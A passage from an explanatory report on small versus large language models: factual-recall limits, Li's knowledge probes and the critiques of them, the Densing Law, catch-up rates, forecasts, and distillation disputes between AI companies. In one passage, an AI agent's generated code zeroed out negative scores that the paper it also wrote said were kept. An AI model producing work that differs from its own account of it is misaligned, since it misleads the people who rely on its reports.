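Models trained on ordinary text probably leave much of this capacity unused. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than they would have without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, they stored only 1.3 times less. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. Developers could therefore fit more facts into a small model, up to its capacity, by choosing and labelling text better.

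Quantization, which compresses a finished model to save memory, can also make it lose facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss at 8 bits per parameter but a large loss at 4. By their figures, a 3.5-billion-parameter model at 8 bits holds more facts than a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, though both take 3.5 gigabytes. Newer compression methods may lose fewer facts, but *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily compressed small models still write rare words they can no longer define.

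The number of facts a mixture-of-experts model can store depends on its total number of parameters, not the number it uses on each token. Allen-Zhu and Li's models with 32 experts used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time, yet ordinary models of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much. So Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has far more room for facts than Qwen3.6-27B, even though the smaller model scored slightly higher at fixing software bugs.

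Code and factual knowledge also benefit from different kinds of scaling. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) compared ways of dividing a fixed training budget between model size and text. The best split put more into parameters for every set of knowledge questions and more into text for every set of coding tasks, including sets the researchers hadn't looked at when they formed their hypothesis.

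### Have small models learned more facts over time?

In April 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, released a test of how a language model's factual recall depends on its size and date. The revised version, Li (2026), *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Li sorted the questions using six reference models of increasing size. The smallest has half a billion parameters, and the largest is Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of the first six tiers contains the questions for which the corresponding model was the smallest to answer correctly, and the seventh contains those that none of the six could answer.

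The table gives an example from each tier and the scores of three open models.

| Tier | Example | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 27 billion | DeepSeek V3, 671 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | Composer of the Enigma Variations | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| 3 | Year of the Battle of Hastings | 26% | 64% | 96% |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 7% | 36% | 89% |
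| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 6% | 15% | 64% |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 3% | 6% | 23% |
| 7 | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies | 13% | 8% | 10% |

The smallest model's 13% score on the last tier probably came from lucky guesses. Across 93 open models, the average score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation.

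Li then tested whether recall at a given size had improved over time, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Under the proposed Densing Law, the model size needed for a given level of benchmark performance halves about every 3.5 months. If factual recall followed the same rule, the score at a fixed size should have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.04 to 0.33, so Li couldn't distinguish the change from zero.

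At the top of that interval, a model could match one about 1.8 times its size from a year earlier. The Densing Law predicts that it would match one nearly 11 times its size, which the data clearly rule out for these questions. Scores rose slowly across three generations of Google's Gemma models. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, both with 27 billion parameters, scored 42.8% and 46.5%, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion, scored 47.0%. But on GPQA Diamond, which requires more reasoning, open models of a fixed size gained about 2 percentage points a month.

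The way Li chose the questions could exaggerate the importance of size. Li dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller reference model had answered them correctly and a larger one hadn't, so larger models do better on the remaining questions by construction. SimpleQA, an independent test of factual recall, doesn't have this problem. Its scores for models of a fixed size rose by only 0.03 percentage points a month, but that comparison covers just ten models.

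Li concludes that factual knowledge doesn't compress. The counting proof supports this for the total amount of knowledge, but not for any particular fact. At 9 bits each, the answers to all 1,400 questions would take about 13,000 bits, which a model with a few thousand parameters can store. A 7-billion-parameter model may fail to give a park's opening date because the date appeared too rarely in its training data, not because the model is full.

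In Li's data, models know the founding years of journals better than the journals' fame would suggest, and the founding years of towns worse. Li's explanation is that citations keep repeating a journal's dates, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. A developer can probably teach a small model a particular field. But three years of progress haven't produced a small model that learns as much general knowledge as a large one from ordinary training.

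### Estimating size from knowledge

Li also runs the downward reading in reverse and estimates a closed model's unknown size from what it knows. The line fitted to the open models is

$$A = 0.242 + 0.159\,\log_{10} N$$

where $A$ is the score as a fraction and $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives about 4.7 trillion parameters.

The score depends on the logarithm of model size, so small errors in the score become large errors in estimated size. An error of three percentage points changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, and the 90% error band extended a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. For GPT-5.5, that band runs from 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. Only two or three of the open models have more than about a trillion parameters,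 so estimates for the largest models are even less certain.

The first version of the study estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and got about 1.5 trillion. A main problem they found was that 9.4% of the test questions were ambiguous or wrong, mostly in the harder tiers. Many of these asked about researchers who share a name with somebody else.

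The other problem was in the scoring. That version took off points for wrong answers, so a small model that guessed at everything could score below zero on the hard tiers. According to Li's paper, these negative scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero. This made small models look more knowledgeable and flattened the line relating score to size, so a given lead in score corresponded to a much larger model.

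Li conceded that the choices mattered too much for any single estimate to be honest, and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. An AI agent had generated the paper and code in about four days, with no outside review. The revised version removes 89 of the questions and the penalty for wrong answers. The finding about time held up much better when Sturb and LawrenceC refitted it with controls for developer and model family. With or without the scoring error, the monthly change at a given size was always within 0.004 of zero.

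Removing the penalty created a different bias, because a model that declines to answer now gets the same score as one that lacks the knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its overall score was 21.5 points lower. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often decline as lower bounds.

A reader of the LessWrong post asked whether the method would overestimate models distilled from larger ones. Another replied that it shouldn't, because learning from a larger model doesn't give the smaller one more room to memorise. But ordinary training probably doesn't fill the available room, and a larger model might help the smaller one use more of it.

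The evidence so far suggests no large distortion. Google trained its Gemma 3 models by distillation, and Li's line puts them at 0.6 to 0.9 times their true sizes. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, used a 12-billion-parameter model to teach one with 1.4 billion. The student could continue 0.07% of the training passages word for word, compared with 0.17% for a model of the same size trained without a teacher. The student had memorised 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the untaught model hadn't. However, these experiments tested memory for passages rather than knowledge of facts, and the main ones covered only further training of existing models.

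Size estimates for individual models can still be far off. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but the estimate from its score is 1.5 trillion. The larger V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but the estimate from its score without reasoning mode is only 181 billion. Li's set of 93 models leaves out some outliers that refuse too often or that later training had damaged, so the error for a model of unknown history may well exceed the published band.

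### The cognitive core

If storing facts takes so many parameters, a developer could leave most of them out. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes Karpathy's description of a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters, built to sacrifice as much encyclopaedic knowledge as possible for ability. According to Goedecke, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has also described such a model as a goal for the company.

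Goedecke illustrates the appeal of small models with a user who asks which email in their inbox matters most. A large model runs that question through parameters that store irrelevant facts, such as the order of the kings of England. A small model could run on a phone all day at almost no cost and search for the occasional fact.

*HRM-Text* (2026) offers some evidence that developers can separate reasoning from knowledge. The model trained on only 40 billion unique tokens, few of them from sources chosen for their facts, and did well on the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K. Those tests need little outside knowledge, so the results show that a model can learn school and competition mathematics without broad factual knowledge. That is a narrower ability than the one Karpathy has in mind.

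Karpathy said in the interview with Patel that a cognitive core also has to notice when it doesn't know something. Gawronsky's *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core* quotes the passage. Li's results suggest that this ability depends more on training than on size. When Google's smaller Gemma models failed to answer a question in the three hardest tiers correctly, they gave a wrong answer 89% to 97% of the time instead of admitting ignorance. OpenAI's small GPT-5 models, mini and nano, did so only 3% to 4% of the time, while the older GPT-4.1 mini did so about 98% of the time.

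Goedecke doubts that a model can learn to reason without concrete cases, and also questions whether a small model has enough parameters to reason well. In Anthropic research that Goedecke cites, a question about dogs activated only a pattern for dogs in a small model, while a large model also had patterns for broader ideas such as animals and pets. If good reasoning relies on such abstractions and a small model has no room for them, looking up facts won't help it reason.

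### When more thinking doesn't help

*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether small reasoning models fail because they think badly or because they lack information. The researchers gave eight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters competition mathematics problems and GPQA Diamond questions without the multiple-choice options. They stopped the models partway through failed attempts and had each one continue several times from the same point. If no continuation reached the right answer, they counted the model as stuck for lack of knowledge.

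They then tried to rescue the stuck attempts by inserting either a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, is that correct?", or a relevant hint that came from a much stronger model and didn't give away the answer. As a control, they inserted hints written for unrelated problems. The relevant hints helped far more than the prompts to reconsider, and the unrelated hints did little. Models also got stuck this way much more often in science than in mathematics.

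This supports the objection to the cognitive core, but "knowledge" is an imprecise word for what the models lacked. A hint from a stronger model may supply a method or a useful first step as well as a fact, and in a mathematics problem it probably does. Some of the stuck models may also have been unlucky, since a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing on all eight continuations.

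On the same problems, the benefit from hints also generally grew with model size, even though the smaller models more often lacked the knowledge that the hints supplied.

### What looking things up can repair

Retrieval, which gives a model access to a search engine or database, works best for facts that can be looked up by name, such as the year a university was founded. The year still takes up 9 bits somewhere, but storing it on a disk costs far less than storing it in a model's parameters. Longer reasoning is not a substitute for retrieval. In Li's tests, turning on reasoning raised scores by an average of 2.3 percentage points, mostly on moderately obscure questions, and the benefit disappeared in the most obscure tier.

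Looking up information is harder when a model lacks the knowledge needed to choose a query. For example, if a model has never learned that two drugs can interact, nothing prompts it to search for the interaction. Even after finding a relevant page, the model has to understand it and use the information in its reasoning, and Lee and colleagues' smaller models were weakest at this.

Training can improve both skills. Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, FlyBy-4B, to reason first and then send questions to stronger models when it got stuck. The stronger models received only its question, not the original problem. Given eight attempts at each of 1,158 hard problems, FlyBy-4B solved 46.0% of them at least once, compared with 21.2% for the model it started from and 41.6% for an unaided 14-billion-parameter model. It also did better than alternatives that retrieved documents. In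 a single attempt, though, it solved only 16.9%.

FlyBy-4B also relied on large models while running. The weakest of its three helper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has 284 billion parameters, and the strongest, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion. The results show what a phone-sized model might do when connected to a data centre, but are little evidence of what it could do offline.

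## How fast do small models catch up with large ones, and can the rate be used to forecast?

A model running offline can use only what its parameters hold, but models of any given size can do more each year. Researchers have measured how fast small models catch up with large ones by tracking the parameters and training compute needed to reach a given score, the delay before a model with the same ability can run on a home computer, and the price of using such a model. Most of their yearly rates fall between about 3 and 60. A forecaster who picks the wrong rate can easily be off by several years.

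### Parameters: the Densing Law

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure called capability density, which is the size a reference model would need to match a given model, divided by that model's actual size. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3.

To estimate that reference size, the researchers first trained six small models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a Chinchilla-style formula, $L = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$. Here $L$ is the loss on the answers to test questions, not on ordinary text. Models this small mostly guess on the tests, so the researchers used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to score. For any other model, they converted its score back to a loss and solved for the reference size $\hat N$, on the assumption that the reference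 model trains on $D_0$ = 1 trillion tokens:

$$\hat N = \left(\frac{L - bD_0^{-\beta}}{a}\right)^{-1/\alpha}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{\hat N}{N}$$

The *Densing Law* preprint calculated the density of 29 open base models (models without instruction training) from their scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Meta's first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The record density doubled about every 3.3 months. The later journal version covered 51 models up to April 2025 and put the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score would fall by a factor of about 11 a year, compared with 12 in the preprint.

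The main objection is to fixing the reference model's training text at 1 trillion tokens. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training text per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. A reference model trained on only 1 trillion tokens needs extra parameters to match a model trained on more, and parameters are a poor substitute for text. On the re-estimated Chinchilla values, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 19-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. Its density is therefore 2.7, solely because it was trained on more text. On the original Chinchilla values, the matching model has 61 billion parameters and the density is nearly 9.

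The problem gets worse as training runs get longer. When a model's loss approaches $bD_0^{-\beta}$, the loss caused by the reference model's limited training text, the calculated reference size goes to infinity. A small improvement in the model can then raise its density sharply.

But longer training can't explain the whole trend. The first Llama trained on more text than the reference model and still had a density below 0.1, probably because its text was worse. Density rose at least thirtyfold from there to reach 3, and by the two calculations above, longer training would account for a factor of roughly 3 to 9. Xiao and colleagues also credit both the amount and the quality of the text.

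Xiao and colleagues conclude that in about three months, a model with half the parameters can match today's best model. That doesn't follow from the trend alone, because the densest models they name are small. Llama-3.1-405B was one of the best open models of its time but not one of the densest. According to Tsinghua University, the team's core hypothesis is that fully trained models made by the same process have the same density at every size. The team thinks developers can't afford to optimise training fully for the largest models. That may well be true, but it makes the law better evidence of progress among small models than of when one of them will match the frontier.

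The rate has also changed before. Measured on MMLU alone, density doubled about every 144 days before ChatGPT's release and every 95 days afterwards. The Densing Law doesn't extend to rare facts either, since Li found almost no improvement in recalling them at a given model size. Sturb and LawrenceC replied that the law was never meant to cover factual recall, though they also called the Densing Law paper "very suspect" without giving reasons.

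Compressing a large model usually lowered its density. Of five models made by pruning or distilling a larger one, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the original. The researchers suspect the other four weren't trained for long enough.

### Training compute

Scher found an even faster rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at the time an average of ten benchmarks, and set a threshold every five points. For each threshold, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025.

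The median line shows the required compute falling by a factor of 16 a year, which means it halves every three months. A mean weighted towards the thresholds Scher judged to have the best data gives a factor of 57, which Scher rounds to 60. At that rate, the required compute halves about every two months.

The slopes for individual thresholds range from about 2 times a year to about 30,000. When Scher added models with less certain compute estimates, one threshold gave a rate above $10^{16}$, based on three models released within nine weeks. Rates calculated over such short periods can be absurdly high. For example, Grok 3 passed 45 points in February 2025, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so with perhaps a tenth of the compute. A tenfold drop every week would be a factor of $10^{52}$ a year, but methods had not improved tenfold in that week.

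Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argued in the comments that such unstable slopes showed the method was unreliable. He also suspected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were driving the result. Their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less.

Scher reran the analysis without those two models. The weighted mean fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong but still preferred the median, because so few models had shifted the mean so much. Scher also removed one model at a time. For eight of the nine thresholds with at least three models, no removal brought the rate below about 8 times a year. The evidence that the rate is well above 3 times a year is therefore much better than the evidence that it is 60.

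Taking other research into account, Scher estimates a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method to check its main results and found factors from 2 to 400 a year, with a median around 10.

Estimates based on pretraining alone are much lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the yearly factor between 2 and 6. Scher's rate also includes gains from later stages of training, such as teaching models to reason, and from using larger models to teach smaller ones.

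The difference matters for regulation. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on restraining dangerous AI, uses a range of 3 to 60. If a rule covers only training runs above a certain amount of compute, regulators have to keep lowering the limit as methods improve. Eventually they might have to monitor individual graphics cards, and the paper predicts that this kind of regulation would then become infeasible.

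### What fits on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured the lag more directly by comparing the best models of any size with the best that run on one RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that cost under $2,500. The smaller models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

The pairs in this table come from Epoch AI's data. LMArena is a site that ranks models based on which of two answers users prefer.

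| Test | Frontier model | Model for one card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4, 31% (June 2023) | Phi 3 Medium, 33% (April 2024) | 10 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3 Opus, 47% (February 2024) | Qwen2.5 32B, 47% (September 2024) | 7 months |
| LMArena | GPT-4o, 1,343 (May 2024) | Gemma 3 27B, 1,363 (March 2025) | 10 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | o1, 52 (December 2024) | Qwen3 30B-A3B, 53 (July 2025) | 8 months |

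A forecaster can use this delay without estimating anyone's training compute. If the delay holds, a model that runs on such a card should match an ability that appears at the frontier today within about a year. A steady delay also means that small models are improving at about the same pace as the frontier, not catching up with it.

Epoch AI warns that the delay in real use may be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. Users also have to compress a 32-billion-parameter model, because at 16 bits per parameter it takes 64 gigabytes, twice what the card holds. The published scores probably come mostly from uncompressed versions.

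As of late November 2026, the August 2025 estimate was still Epoch AI's latest for consumer hardware. Its newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, many of them far too big for one graphics card. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. On cybersecurity, the gap was 6 to 7 months in October 2026. These figures measure how soon a frontier ability becomes available to download, not how soon it will run on consumer hardware.

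### The price of a given score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and late 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens it used on the benchmark by the lowest price per token any provider charged. The main analysis excluded any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one.

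Some of the decline in prices comes from competition and cheaper hardware. To reduce the effect of competition, the researchers looked separately at open models. Any provider can run these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. The researchers then adjusted for hardware costs, which had fallen by about 30% a year. The table shows the factor by which prices fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals.

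| Benchmark | All models | Open models | Open models, adjusted for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| AIME-style mathematics | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

The researchers interpret the remaining factor of about 3 as progress in methods, but it depends heavily on which models they include. When they included all open models, not just those that improved on price or score, the adjusted factor was 1.9 for mathematics and 0.85 for GPQA Diamond, where the adjusted price therefore rose. Developers may have been optimising the added models for something else, such as speed. For SWE-bench Verified, the interval is wide enough to include no progress.

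The rate also depended on the level of ability, so a forecaster shouldn't expect one rate to hold at every level. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and by only 1.7 for the lowest. One possible reason, Gundlach and colleagues suggest, is that developers of stronger models made more use of distillation or mixture-of-experts designs.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls the cost of use the ideal thing to measure but criticises this estimate for relying on two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes compares the factor of 3 with Epoch AI's eight-month halving time for training compute and a guess of 4 times a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The numbers are close, but they only weakly support each other, because a price can fall while training compute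 stays the same.

### Why the rates differ

Training compute is roughly $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, so a model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the training text takes about as much compute to train as the larger model. The price of an answer depends on the number of parameters used per token, the number of tokens in the answer, the hardware, and the provider's profit.

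A reasoning model can take less compute to train than an older model but cost more to use. Scher compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model that came out about seven and a half months later and scored higher. Training compute fell elevenfold, from about $8.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to $7.8 \times 10^{23}$. But the newer model produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and Scher estimated that the cost of running the tests rose elevenfold, from $3.40 to $38.

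Prices per token do not reflect this increase. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A user whose new model writes seven times as many tokens saves much less than that.

Scher and Shah disagree about how much the extra cost of use matters. Scher thinks it is minor for catastrophic risks, citing a study in which language models developed cybersecurity exploits for about $24 per success. Shah agrees that cost wouldn't matter much for a task that cheap, but thinks it does matter for economically useful tasks at the edge of what models can do now.

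Later models may also score well because their developers trained them for the tests. The index in Scher's analysis included tasks for AI agents, which few developers were training for in 2023, so older models look weaker on it than they did on the tests used at the time. Xiao and colleagues avoided instruction-trained models partly for this reason, but they acknowledge that many developers now add similar exercises to pretraining. Both problems make catch-up look faster than it is.

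The measured rate also depends on which model is the starting point. The first model to reach a given level of performance often uses more compute than necessary, so part of the later fall in compute comes from removing that waste. Anyone trying to match Grok 3 can benefit from this saving, but it is a poor guide to how quickly developers will match a model that used its compute well.

### A worked forecast

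Suppose that a frontier model trained with $C_0$ FLOP is the first to have some ability. If the compute needed then falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the time until a developer can reach the same ability with $C_1$ FLOP is

$$t = \frac{\log(C_0/C_1)}{\log r}$$

For an ability first reached at $10^{26}$ FLOP, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Compute available | 3 times a year | 16 times a year | 60 times a year |
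|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 2.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 4.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 6.3 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

With Scher's 80% range of 2 to 200 times a year, the wait for a thousandfold reduction to $10^{23}$ FLOP could be 1.3 to 10 years. The catch-up rates are better for predicting when a developer who can use existing models will match a benchmark score. The pretraining rate of about 3 times a year is closer to what better pretraining alone would achieve. There is little data to support extending either to a thousandfold reduction. Scher's longest lines cover about two and a half years, and every line for a score of 30 or more covers less than nine months.

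The trend would break if the ability required a minimum model size. Suppose it needs at least 50 billion parameters, and a model of that size has to train on at least 1 trillion tokens. The smallest possible training run is then $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. If the required compute falls 16-fold a year, it reaches that level after 2.1 years and stops falling. The table's forecast that it will reach $10^{23}$ FLOP after 2.5 years would never come true, even though the data would fit the trend perfectly for the first two years.

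Forecasters would probably see signs of a real floor before models reached it. In the re-estimated Chinchilla fit, the compute needed to match Chinchilla rises steeply as models shrink towards the floor. If models with a given ability keep getting smaller but take more and more compute to train, they may be approaching a floor. Forecasters should then stop extrapolating, even if model size is still falling steadily.

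Forecasts for small budgets also depend on whether new methods work at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better methods help only developers who have enough compute to use them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates from an earlier study that improvements independent of scale reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 2.6 between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, about 9% a year, a thousandfold reduction would take nearly 80 years.

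Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that progress is about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed, based on results from contests to train small models quickly. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction would take about 15 years. The estimate is far too low as a forecast because it leaves out most of what has helped small models recently, including better text and larger teachers. The much faster rates in Scher's data therefore probably depend on developers continuing to improve the training text and on small models having stronger models to learn from.

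### What happened to the September 2026 forecast?

Scher and Shah each recorded a prediction that could have tested the catch-up rate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after training with an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher and Shah predicted the least training compute that any model would have used to reach 65 by 29 September 2026.

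| Forecaster | Central estimate | 80% range | Implied reduction in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | $6 \times 10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | 13-fold (4 to 63) |
| Scher | $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ to $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 20-fold (2 to 200) |

The forecasts were closer than one might expect from the argument about the method. Shah added that the predicted reduction would overstate true progress in methods, for instance because developers would tune later models to the tests.

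Neither prediction can be settled as written, because Artificial Analysis changed the index. Top scores had reached 73 on the version in use when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp came out, but VentureBeat reported that the best models scored 50 or below on version 4.0. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly mastered it, and added harder tests. Days later it changed the index again and gave Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models available, a score of 53 on the new version. By then, scoring 65 was far harder than matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

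Scores on individual tests can't replace the old index. VibeThinker-3B, for example, came close to the related DeepSeek V3.2 in competition mathematics but fell well short of it in science. To settle the forecasts, someone would have to run the original ten tests on the small models released by the deadline and get reliable figures for their training compute, which many developers don't publish.

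## Does a large model have to come first?

Researchers measured the fast catch-up rates while frontier models were still improving, so we can't use those rates to predict how small models would progress if frontier models stopped improving. If Byrnes is right that small models improve mainly by learning from larger ones, their progress would soon slow. If they don't need larger models to learn from, a small model might be the first to reach some new ability.

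Karpathy claims that models have to get larger before they can get smaller, which is a strong version of the view that small models depend on large ones. A milder version is that a small model could be trained without a teacher but would need more compute or a few more years. Most of the evidence for dependence supports only the milder version.

### How much compute a teacher saves

Developers of small models do use large ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes the practice spreading from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual training examples for Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that relying too heavily on such distillation could leave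 developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) gives the most useful estimate of the saving. It asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up, and concludes that distillation can probably cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

The evidence is patchy, as the essay acknowledges. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which by the $6ND$ rule means about a sixth of the compute. But distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

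OpenAI's "mini" models are the other main example. Judging by how fast they run, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models used to train them. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but this understates the difference, because most questions people ask a chatbot aren't hard enough to separate a good model from a very good one. The mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test factual recall.

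The compute saving can be far larger for a single skill. In Epoch AI's analysis of the Qwen models that learned from R1, distillation seemed to reduce compute several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by a factor of hundreds or more on the MATH benchmark. A forecaster who looked only at mathematics would greatly underestimate how much compute a small model needs to learn everything its teacher can do.

There are also limits on how small the student can be. The smallest R1 distillations showed that very small students lose more than a minimal amount of performance. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, is therefore too generous to such students when it describes distillation as transferring abilities with "minimal performance loss". According to Epoch AI's essay, a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher is unlikely to keep the same broad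 set of abilities. The essay adds that reasoning across many kinds of task usually also takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which a developer has to run for itself.

Epoch AI estimated what a company with less compute can do, which is slightly different from what a model with fewer parameters can do. DeepSeek, for example, had much less compute than OpenAI but still built a model with 671 billion parameters. The several-fold figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how much compute a developer can save by using a teacher model, but not to how small the developer can make a model.

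### What companies say about their rivals

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of violating its terms by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, a figure Epoch AI takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert, MiniMax collected more than 100 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.5 billion. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into its small models. So MiniMax could have had plenty of material for a whole stage of training, while DeepSeek's 1.5 billion tokens look more like a supplement for particular skills.

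Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this is true, MiniMax evidently thought a newer teacher was worth having. Anthropic claims that these developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. But its evidence is about what the developers collected, and it doesn't report how much their models improved as a result.

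OpenAI has made similar accusations. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo in February accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its models. OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) that it had stopped a campaign to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. According to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

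OpenAI followed this in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which presents distillation as a safety problem. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes an experiment from it. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that saw exact reasoning did better than those that saw only summaries. This suggests that detailed reasoning is valuable for training student models. But both groups saw the reasoning in some form, so the comparison doesn't show how well a student would have done without it.

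OpenAI also reported that attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra in an internal test, down from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra. If such defences work in practice, they will create a rough natural experiment, because rivals that depended on this reasoning should fall further behind unless they find another model to learn from or already have enough data.

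Both companies have an interest in the answer. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that they pressed the US government to act against Chinese distillation. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, a position that is harder to defend if rivals catch up without copying. These interests don't make the accusations false, but they are a reason to want independent evidence of how much distillation has helped the rivals' models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

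### Progress without a stronger teacher

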